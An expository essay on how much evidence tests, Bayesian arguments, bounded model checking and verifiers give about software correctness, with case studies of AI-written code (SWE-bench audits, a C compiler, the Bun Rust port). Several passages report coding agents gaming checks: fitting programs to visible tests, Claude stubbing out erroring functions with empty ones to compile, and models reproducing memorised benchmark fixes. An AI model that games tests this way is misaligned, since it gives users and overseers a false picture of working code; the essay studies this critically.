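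The proof assumes that pA and pB are known. In practice people only have opinions about them, and one doubt may affect both, such as whether the engineers understood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for shared mistakes of this kind. With C = 10^-5, pA = 10^-3 and pB = 10^-2, the pair fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, which they chose because assessors customarily refuse to believe anything much smaller. pB is also a judgement, and they say nobody has experience in assessing it. They think a formal proof and extensive analysis could justify a figure between 10^-2 and 10^-4, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

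Littlewood and Rushby suggest giving pB a meaning beyond opinion by treating the program as a random pick from all those that the same development process might have produced. With a human team, most of those programs are never written, but a language model can generate them. A laboratory could have the model write a thousand programs for similar tasks, find out which are right by proof or exhaustive testing, and use the fraction that are right as t. The estimate would apply only to tasks of similar difficulty, though, and tasks small enough to check completely may be easier than those for which anybody needs the estimate.

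### Assuming the worst about everything else

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor state only the part of a prior they actually believe, such as the probability t that the system never fails. The method then finds the complete prior that agrees with this part and makes the desired claim least probable after the tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this problem for the claim that a system will survive its next m demands. They prove that if the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, the worst prior concentrates each probability on a single rate in (or at the edge of) its range.

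If the assessor states only t, the remaining 1 − t therefore sits at one failure rate p. Write y for (1 − p)^n. After n passes, the chance of surviving another n demands is

(t + (1 − t)y^2) / (t + (1 − t)y),

and the smallest value this can take is 2√t / (1 + √t). For t = 0.5 that is 83%, for t = 0.9 it is 97%, and for t = 0.1 it is 48%. At t = 0.5 the worst p is about 0.9/n. A program that failed much more often would probably have failed during the tests, and one that failed much less often would probably survive the next n demands as well.

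In the worst case, testing adds nothing to the probability that the system will never fail, unless the assessor has some other reason to exclude very rare failures. However large n is, that probability after the tests approaches t as p approaches zero. Testing can still add a great deal to the probability that the system survives any fixed number of demands.

An assessor who assumes less about the failure rate needs more passes. If an assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, 4,602 passes are enough for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who keeps from that prior only the probabilities that the rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case, this assessor needs 46,861 passes. An assessor who states only t can conclude nothing after even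 one failure, because the worst-case chance of survival drops to zero and later passes can't raise it.

The method stops assessors from relying on beliefs they can't defend, but they still have to defend t. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that it is still an open question how best to get even a partial prior from varied evidence.

### What the calculations assume

Both the rule of three and the Bayesian results can go badly wrong unless five conditions hold:

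- The test inputs resemble those in use. If 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind that the test generator never produces, the upper limit becomes about 3/n + 1%, and no amount of testing brings it below 1%. An attacker who picks inputs in order to cause a failure doesn't follow the operational profile at all.
- The tests are independent. Suppose that 30,000 tests come from 300 sessions of 100, and that the tests in a session all pass or all fail together. The tester then really has 300 results, and the limit is 1% instead of one in 10,000. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if tests may be correlated and other evidence is weak, more passes can even lower a conservative assessor's confidence. Presumably this is because a very long run of passes may mean that the tests were nearly copies of one another.
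- The oracle is right. An oracle that overlooks half of all failures at random doubles the limit to 6/n. If the oracle and the program rest on the same misunderstanding, as can easily happen when one language model writes both, no number of tests will reveal it.
- The system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. Starting the count again after each fix seems strict, but Salako and Muhammad report an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. For the assessor who needed 4,602 passes, one failure raises the total number of tests to 9,229.
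- Nobody fitted the program to the tests.

The last condition matters most for AI-written code, because a coding agent often sees the tests and revises its program until they all pass. If a program looks up the answers to 3,000 random tests in a table, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1%, while its true failure rate may be close to 100%. The rule fails here because the probability of passing n tests is (1 − p)^n only when the tests are drawn independently of the program. A program written to match the tests is certain to pass them, whatever its failure rate p.

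The problem arises even if the agent never sees a test. Suppose it writes 100 programs, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and the programs fail on unrelated inputs. The agent submits the first program to pass 300 random tests. Each program has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of passing, so the tests would catch a single faulty program about 95% of the time. With 100 programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951^100, or more than 99%, so the agent will almost certainly submit a faulty program.

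If the agent learns only whether each attempt passed or failed, the 95% limit for N attempts rises from 3/n to about (3 + ln N)/n, which is 7.6/n for 100 attempts. But if the agent sees the test inputs, N has to include every program it might have written in response to them. There are 2^8000 possible programs of one kilobyte, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 5.5 million tests instead of 3,000. Testers need far fewer tests if they draw new ones after the program is finished and keep them from the agent. The original 3/n limit then applies again, as long as nobody uses the results to revise the program.

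### Random tests and chosen tests

Programmers mostly choose test inputs that they expect to cause trouble, such as an empty list or the largest number a format can hold. These tests can find errors that random tests practically never would, such as the one in Java's absolute-value function.

Passing a thousand chosen tests doesn't put a limit on the failure rate, though, because nobody knows what share of the inputs in use each test represents. It is evidence against the particular errors those tests would have exposed, and how strongly it counts against other errors depends on how well the programmer guessed where they might be. Random tests require no such guess, but someone has to know the operational profile, which may be no easier for a new product. They also tend to find errors in the order in which users would meet them, so they are well suited to reducing everyday failures but tend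 to find a very rare error late, even if it would kill people.

A tester can use chosen tests while the program is still changing, since a failure at that stage only leads to another revision. The random tests should come afterwards, on the final version, because any change made in response to them requires a new set.

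## AI-written programs that pass their tests

The 3/n limit doesn't apply when an agent has fitted its program to the tests. Researchers can still measure how reliable a pass is by examining passing programs more severely. They have done this with extra tests, human reviewers and attempted proofs, and found many wrong programs that had passed and many tests that reject correct programs.

### Wrong programs that passed

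In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, reports that roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the larger suite. A solution that passed the original tests therefore had at most about a two-in-three chance of being correct.

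SWE-bench, also from 2023, uses real software. Each task is a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write a *patch*, a code change that solves it. The tests come from the project's own history. Some fail before the project's fix and pass after it, and others check that unrelated functions still work. The model sees none of them. Amrollahi and colleagues cite two re-examinations of patches that had passed. Of the patches SWE-Bench+ (2024) audited, it classed 55% as suspicious. UTBoost (2025), which used a language model to write more tests, found 92 wrong patches and leaderboard scores that were 6 to 7 percentage points too high.

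METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked maintainers, the people who decide which patches such projects accept. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked for fairness. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and weren't told who had written any of the patches. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches again. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed.

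Some of the rejected patches were counterexamples, because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the share of wrong patches was presumably well below half. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried to settle correctness by proof. They used 342 small tasks in Lean, which is also a programming language. Each task had a formal specification and some tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program per task. If a program passed the tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification, and then up to 50 to prove that it didn't.

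| Benchmark and model | Programs | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 142 | 29 | 0 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 189 | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 153 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The models left 316 of the 382 passing programs undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these are probably correct, and every one they inspected was correct. Their experiment therefore measures how often these two models could produce a proof, and we can infer little from it about how often a passing program is wrong. The lack of disproofs is also weak evidence that the programs are correct, because the model had to guess a failing input and then prove in Lean that it failed. Where a computer can evaluate the specification's condition, running each program on a million random inputs would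 probably have been a more severe search for counterexamples.

They also wrote specifications for six old errors that the tests in SWE-bench's projects had missed. One was in a function that should produce the *derangements* of a list, the rearrangements in which no item keeps its place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so it worked for any sorted list but returned [1, 0] when given [1, 0].

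Their specification catches this error, but they already knew about the error when they wrote it. A *property-based test*, which generates random inputs and checks the property on each output, would also catch the error once somebody had written down the property. Every unsorted list of distinct items exposes the error, so a random ordering of three distinct items exposes it five times out of six.

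### Correct programs that failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, selected from those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests or descriptions so flawed that even an excellent programmer would find the task extremely difficult or impossible.

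In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints in Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.

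The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. In a review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

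Some of the broken tasks had tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault engineers named most often in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such tests, because it only looked at tasks that a model often failed. METR mostly looked at patches that had passed, so it mostly found patches that had been wrongly accepted. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found wrongly rejected patches on only one task. Neither study gives an error rate for the whole benchmark.

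### A C compiler written by parallel agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic's Carlini in early 2026, describes a much larger program. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard suite from GCC, the standard free C compiler. It can also build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

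Carlini reports that the compiler can't build every project, and that its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of the translation, still had bugs. On one type of processor, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that piece. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

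In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes the more serious charge that the compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and won't generalise. He gives no example, and Carlini doesn't mention any hard-coded values. The claim that it won't generalise is too strong, since a compiler that only stored the answers to its tests could not build Linux, and de Moura acknowledges that this one does.

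But Linux wasn't an independent check, because it had become one of the tests the agents were trying to pass. After they reached 99% on the test suites, Carlini set them to work on real projects such as SQLite and Redis, and later on Linux, until those compiled too. A fairer check would use projects the agents had never worked on. Carlini says only that the compiler builds many projects but not all.

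His experience with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, is better evidence for de Moura's concern. That model had produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so passing the suites was very little evidence that it could compile the programs people would want to compile.

When the agents tested the compiler on Linux, they all ran into the same bug at first and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again.

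This is a form of *differential testing*, which compares a program with another that should do the same job. Nobody has to write a specification, but the method can't reveal an error that both programs share. The agents also found pairs of files that worked separately and failed together, which testing one file at a time would have missed.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rules out most such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which now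 owns it, so his account is not neutral.

Bun's existing test suite had 60,624 tests on Linux, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. Sumner accepted the port when all of them passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and says he didn't skip or delete any.

At least one test failed because the Rust version was better than the old one. The test required an error message for a file with 25,000 nested tables, which the old version couldn't handle. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it could read the file.

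By 8 July the developers knew of 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes four in detail:

- In Zig, a function call inside an `assert` always runs. In Rust, a call inside a `debug_assert!` disappears from the version that users get. This broke automatic reloading for some web projects, although it worked in the developers' debug builds.
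- Bun crashed when it read text in a two-byte format with an odd number of bytes. The old code had ignored the extra byte.
- A placeholder value cut the number of long filenames that Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects have more.
- One command printed a stray letter, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

More tests of the same kind might not have found the filename error, however many there were, because it needed an unusually large project.

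Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, objected to relying on the suite at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anybody should trust the suite with a million lines of new Rust if it had missed so many errors in the Zig code. Sumner's own figures partly support Kelley. The Rust version fixes 128 errors that were still in the last Zig release, so a program with at least that many errors had passed the suite.

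That is a good reason not to call Bun correct, but we can't work out what share of errors a test suite catches just from the number it has missed. When the Rust version first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and the agents had to fix every cause before Sumner accepted the port. Compared with that, 19 known regressions is a fairly small number.

There was also evidence besides the test suite. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, and the Rust compiler checked memory use in all but the roughly 4% of the code marked `unsafe`. Kelley called the code unreviewed, which is wrong unless only human review counts.

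The number of regressions may well have grown since July, because the 19 regressions were found before most users had the Rust version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used it since 17 June, and Sumner says that barely anyone noticed. But as of 19 July, the latest ordinary release was still the Zig version from May (Willison 2026).

The developers also began *fuzzing* the parts of Bun that read files, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes. Some of the errors may also have been in the Zig code. Sumner says the team had already been fuzzing other parts of the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him they weren't fuzzing anything.

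### Why a pass may count for less when a model wrote the code

Human programmers also write wrong programs that pass tests. A pass can be weaker evidence for a model's code than for a person's in three ways, and people can partly correct for each.

**The tests guided the writing.** An agent that works towards a passing result may get one without doing what the user wanted. During the Bun port, Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. This stopped after he changed the instructions for the copies of Claude that reviewed the code.

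Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a similar case. A user of the security company's plagiarism detector asked Claude to fix a crash. Claude rewrote a complicated function, which stopped the crash but also removed all the output. The real cause was a pair of filenames that differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac couldn't tell apart. The rewrite failed the detector's existing tests, which hadn't guided the change.

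Tests that an agent hasn't worked to pass can therefore expose this kind of error, but only if they are thorough. SWE-bench's tests are hidden from the model, yet METR's maintainers judged that some patches that passed them didn't solve the problem.

**If the same model wrote the code and the tests, the tests can share the code's mistakes**, for example when the request was ambiguous. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied 191 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 203 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7. About five in six of these bugs were visible in a plain-language description of what the program did. Of the visible bugs, 44% for DeepSeek and 47% for Claude came from ambiguous requests. For example, a program might discard records that the user wanted to keep.

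Yuan and colleagues argue that tests written from the same request inherit its ambiguity. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often it happens. Their bug counts also depend on the benchmark's tests. If a request was ambiguous and the tests accepted only one reading, OpenAI's auditors might have blamed the task instead of the program.

Tests written by a different model may still miss the first model's mistakes. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three gave the same answer, and none mentioned that C, unlike Python, doesn't define the result for the largest number its format can hold. A differential test that ran both versions on that number would probably reveal the difference, because the C program's output doesn't depend on how a model interprets the request. For the same reason,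 it helped that Bun's tests existed before the port.

**The tests or solutions were in the training data.** OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

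If a model copies a fix that the project accepted, the patch is probably more reliable than one it had to invent. But a benchmark score that includes remembered fixes will overstate how likely the model's new programs are to be correct, because for those there may be nothing to remember. New tasks that nobody has published avoid this problem. SWE-Bench Pro, which is partly public, seems to suffer less from it, since OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

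### What tests are good for

Tests are still useful for finding errors. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, the tests rejected 131 programs before anybody attempted a proof. On VeriBench, they rejected about half of the programs that compiled. The models later made up to 50 attempts to disprove the correctness of each remaining undecided program, but identified no wrong ones.

Tests are also easy to rerun after every change, so agents can use them to find their next task. In the Bun port, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Orosz lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating such a port. A project without one would have to write it first, and that work is easy to overlook because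 Bun already had a suite.

Running a program can also reveal errors that nobody thought to rule out in a specification. Each time the old version of Bun combined a certain project's files into one, it failed to release about 3 megabytes of memory. After 2,000 repetitions it was using 6.7 gigabytes, while the Rust version was using 0.6 gigabytes. A specification of what the output files should contain would not have ruled out this error, because the output was right every time. Carlini's agents could also tell that a kernel didn't work without a formal description of everything Linux does.

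Amrollahi and colleagues give examples that favour specifications, such as a database that is left inconsistent if the power fails between two writes. Ordinary tests would miss this because they run to the end without a power cut. A specification can cover every moment at which the power might fail, but only if its author thought of power cuts.

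## Searches that cover every case up to a bound

An ordinary test checks one run of a program. *Bounded model checking* covers every input, but only for runs up to a chosen length. If the model includes power cuts, the check also covers every moment in those runs when the power could fail.

### Turning the search into a formula

The method treats a system as a set of states with steps between them. To find out whether some run of at most k steps violates the specification, the checker builds a formula:

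1. It introduces variables for k + 1 successive states, s0 to sk.
2. It requires s0 to be an initial state.
3. It requires each later state to follow from the previous one by a single step of the system.
4. It requires at least one of the k + 1 states to violate the specification.

A *solver* then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a violating run step by step. If it proves that none exist, no run of at most k steps violates the specification. Solvers can rule out large groups of inputs at once, so they cover far more than a tester could run. Users typically start at k = 0 and raise k until a counterexample appears, as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes.

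Suppose a counter c holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0. At each step it reads an input bit. A 1 increases c by 1, and a 0 resets it to 0. The specification is that c never reaches 200, so the shortest counterexample is 200 ones in a row. With k = 100, c can't exceed 100, so the formula has no solution and the checker reports no error. With k = 200, the solver will find the error if it has time to finish.

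Random testing would practically never find this error, since the probability that 200 random bits are all ones is 2^-200, or about 6 × 10^-61. The bounded check's chance q of finding it is 0 for every k below 200 and 1 from there on, so raising the bound from 100 to 199 takes a lot of computing time and leaves q at 0.

### When a bounded result is a proof

*Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines a bound k as a *completeness threshold* if the absence of violations up to k implies that there are none at all. For the counter, k = 255 is such a threshold. The counter has only 256 states, and the shortest run to any state never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make the run shorter. So if the counter can reach 200 at all, it can do so within 255 steps.

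The same argument gives a threshold of 2^n − 1 for any system with n bits of memory. For a program with three 32-bit variables, that is about 8 × 10^28 steps, so people need smaller thresholds.

Suppose a programmer repairs the counter by making it go from 149 to 0 regardless of the bit. It can now reach only the values 0 to 149, and k = 149 is a threshold. In general, if a specification forbids certain states, a search is long enough if it covers as many steps as the system needs to reach all its reachable states. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) points out that finding that number can take a lot of computation, because it requires knowing which states the system can reach.

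*Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes a cruder threshold, the length of the longest run from an initial state that never repeats a state. A solver can find this without any outside knowledge. For the repaired counter, the solver would search for a run of 150 steps through 151 different states. None exists, so the shortest counterexample, if there were one, would have at most 149 steps. For some other systems, this threshold is much higher than necessary. If each of a million states can lead directly to every other, any state can be reached from any other in one step, but the longest run without a repetition has 999,999 steps.

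Many loops in programs have a limit that is easier to confirm. A checker for C or Rust copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and can add an *unwinding assertion*, which fails if any run needs another iteration, meaning the bound was too small. If a loop goes through a list of at most eight items and the checker copies its body eight times, the assertion holds and the result covers every run on such a list.

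*k-induction* can prove a specification without any threshold. The solver has to show that two things are impossible:

- a run from an initial state that violates the specification in one of its first k states;
- k successive states, reachable or not, that all meet the specification and lead to one that violates it.

If a violation of the specification can't occur among the first k states of a run or right after k consecutive states that meet it, then no run violates the specification, because the first violation would have to occur in one of those two places.

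For the repaired counter, k = 1 isn't enough, because 199 meets the specification and leads to 200. The counter never reaches 199, but the second condition covers unreachable states too. The proof succeeds with k = 51, which is less than the threshold of 149. A run can only get to 200 through the 50 values from 150 to 199, and nothing leads to 150, because the counter goes from 149 to 0. If the programmer had made the counter return to 0 from every value of 149 or more, k = 1 would have been enough, because nothing would lead to 200.

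K-induction can also fail for every k. If an input of 0 left the repaired counter unchanged instead of setting it to 0, a counter starting at 199 could stay there for any number of steps before moving to 200. The counter never reaches 199 from its initial state, so the specification still holds, but basic k-induction can't prove it. One remedy is to require the k states to be different. Another is to prove the stronger claim that c is always below 150, which is an invariant like those in the first section and needs only k = 1.

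### A small set of tests that is enough

Sometimes a theorem shows that a small set of inputs covers all the others. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of pairs of positions. The network takes each pair in order, compares the items at those positions, and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Sixteen different items can arrive in 16! orders, or about 2 × 10^13, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about eight months. By the *0-1 principle*, a network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones sorts every list of 16 items. There are 2^16 = 65,536 such lists, and testing them all at the same rate takes less than a tenth of a second.

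The proof turns any failure into a failure on zeros and ones:

1. Suppose the network gets some list wrong, so that a larger item a ends up before a smaller item b.
2. Replace every item in the original list by 1 if it is larger than b, and by 0 otherwise.
3. This replacement never reverses the order of two items. At each pair of positions, the network therefore puts the replacements of the same two items in the same places as before (if both have the same replacement, it doesn't matter whether they swap).
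4. The network now puts a 1 where it had put a and a 0 where it had put b. The 1 comes before the 0, so the network fails on a list of zeros and ones.

The principle holds for sorting networks, where the positions to compare don't depend on the items, but not for arbitrary sorting programs. A program that counts the zeros, then returns that many zeros followed by ones, sorts all 65,536 lists correctly and gets nearly everything else wrong. A program that only compares and moves items can also pass every test and still be wrong. For example, it might sort correctly unless its first three items are in strictly increasing order, in which case it returns them reversed. No list of zeros and ones contains three different values, so the tests never trigger the error.

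This makes the 0-1 principle useful for checking designs from an untrusted AI. If the AI delivers a list of pairs of positions, anybody can see that it is a sorting network, and passing all 65,536 tests then proves it correct. If it delivers Python code instead, someone must first establish that the code behaves like a network on every input.

### Do errors show up on small inputs?

Most programs have no such theorem, and people rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, that most errors appear on some small input. If it is true, trying every small input should find most errors. One scope used in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) limits whole numbers to the range −3 to 3 and arrays to at most three items. Only 400 arrays of whole numbers fit within these limits, so a tester can easily try them all.

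*Etna* (2026) provides some evidence for the hypothesis. It measured how many random inputs a tester needed to find errors in programs that handle binary search trees, as the trees grew from three to 30 nodes. Small trees were generally sufficient, and for some errors large trees made the search much slower. This was partly because some properties involve several related inputs, and a tester that draws inputs independently is less likely to get a related set when the trees are large.

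*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a similar idea on programs that compute large arrays of numbers. Its tool, Dirigo, checks one entry of the output at a time. A search of this kind found 226 errors, 218 of them on the first entry it tried. The rarest two affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of the entries. Dirigo found these after checking 32 and 1,289 entries in an order chosen by a heuristic, but missed both after checking 668 and 9,083 entries in sequence.

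The 226 errors include only those that Dirigo found, and a program with an error in one entry out of a billion would probably have passed. The hypothesis is also only about most errors, and exceptions can matter, such as Bun's filename error, which only large projects exposed. A clean search up to some size is therefore good evidence against common mistakes in logic, but weak evidence against errors that involve limits on size, memory or time.

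### Designs made by proposing and refuting

Engineers also use searches for counterexamples to create designs. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a learner proposes a design, a refuter looks for a counterexample, and the learner uses it to improve the design. The loop stops when the refuter finds none. A coding agent that revises a program until a checker reports no more errors works similarly.

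*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) applies the loop to controllers, such as one that keeps a pendulum upright. The method learns a controller together with a neural network that serves as a *Lyapunov function*, V. Such a function works like energy. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If V meets these conditions throughout a region, a system that starts close enough to the resting state will return to it.

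An example shows how the loop runs, with one adjustable number in place of a neural network. Suppose x changes at the rate x^3 + u, and the controller sets u = −ax. The learner has to choose a value of a that makes x return to 0 from anywhere between −2 and 2. With V = x^2, the rate of change of V is 2x(x^3 − ax) = 2x^2 (x^2 − a), which must be negative everywhere in the range except at 0.

1. The learner proposes a = 1. The refuter finds x = 1.5, where V increases at a rate of 5.6.
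2. The learner proposes a = 3, which is large enough for x = 1.5. The refuter finds x = 1.9, where x^2 is 3.61.
3. The learner proposes a = 5. Since x^2 is at most 4 in this range, no counterexample exists.

Suppose the learner proposes a = 3.99 in the last round and the refuter tries only 1,000 random points. The condition fails only within about 0.0025 of either end of the range, so the refuter has a 29% chance of missing every counterexample. If it does, the loop stops and delivers a controller that lets a system starting at 1.999 drift away from 0. More rounds with a weak refuter don't make the final design safe, because each faulty proposal gives the refuter another chance to miss every counterexample.

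For the result to be a proof, the refuter must be exhaustive. Neural Lyapunov Control uses dReal, a solver for formulas about real numbers. Since no solver can decide every formula that contains functions such as sine, dReal is only *delta-complete*. Given a small number δ, it returns one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. If the formula describes a violation, there is none.
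- "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution if one relaxes its conditions by δ. The original formula may have no solution, so the counterexample may be a false alarm.

A checker that accepts a design only after the first answer is sound but incomplete. For example, with a = 5 and δ = 0.01, a search for points where V fails to decrease could return x = 0.01. V does decrease there, but only at a rate of 0.001, which is within the tolerance. Such false alarms are unavoidable very close to the resting state, where V hardly changes. Neural Lyapunov Control therefore leaves out a small region around the resting state, whose size depends on a number ε, and chooses δ much smaller than ε. The proof doesn't cover the states inside that region.

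Even with an exhaustive refuter, the loop may never stop. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), which finds Lyapunov functions for systems described by polynomials, acknowledges that the number of rounds can be infinite. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extends the approach to other certificates, such as functions that show that a system never enters a dangerous region. Neural networks again provide the candidates and a solver has to prove each one, so an accepted certificate is valid however unreliable the learner is, as long as the solver is right.

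### Neural-network verifiers that proved false claims

The solver is sometimes wrong, and tools that verify neural networks provide some of the clearest examples because people have tested them with claims they knew to be false. A typical claim is that a network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. The tools mostly calculate bounds on the network's output, and these bounds can be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Splitting the interval for x into ten equal parts and bounding each part narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounds that are too wide create more work but never hide a violation, so the method is sound if the tool implements it correctly.

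Testing whether a tool does so is hard, because nobody knows the right answer for claims that no tool can refute. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel certain chosen inputs and to withstand attacks elsewhere. They discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, which left 206.

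Three of the four verifiers they tested "proved" some claims that these counterexamples refute. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of the 30 false claims about three of the networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but didn't find the cause. The other two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with a layer that averages small squares of an image. Both relied on the same library, which assumed that neighbouring squares never overlap or leave gaps. When squares did overlap or leave gaps, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Agreement between the two was therefore no evidence that either was right.

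Zhou and colleagues reported the error, and the library's developers fixed it. On most of the networks, no verifier made a false claim. The benchmark also became part of the yearly competition for such tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every claim in the benchmark had a counterexample, so any "proof" of one probably meant the verifier had an error.

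A verifier without programming errors can still be wrong about the running network, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so a verifier can prove that the output is positive for every input between 0.5 and 1. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the output is 0 for all of these inputs. The format has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so each sum rounds down to 16,777,216.

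Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually much smaller, but they can decide cases near the boundary between two labels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers had to change their rules because of this. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Counterexamples now have to meet the input conditions exactly. If the output is off by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its answer doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. A different version of the software that runs the network may still change the result in a borderline case.

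A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so a guess raised a tool's expected score only if it had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. But the organisers usually didn't know the right answer. They treated a disputed proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no other tool could refute would have earned the full 10 points. The report counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. It lists them for eight of the 13 tools, from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for an early prototype.

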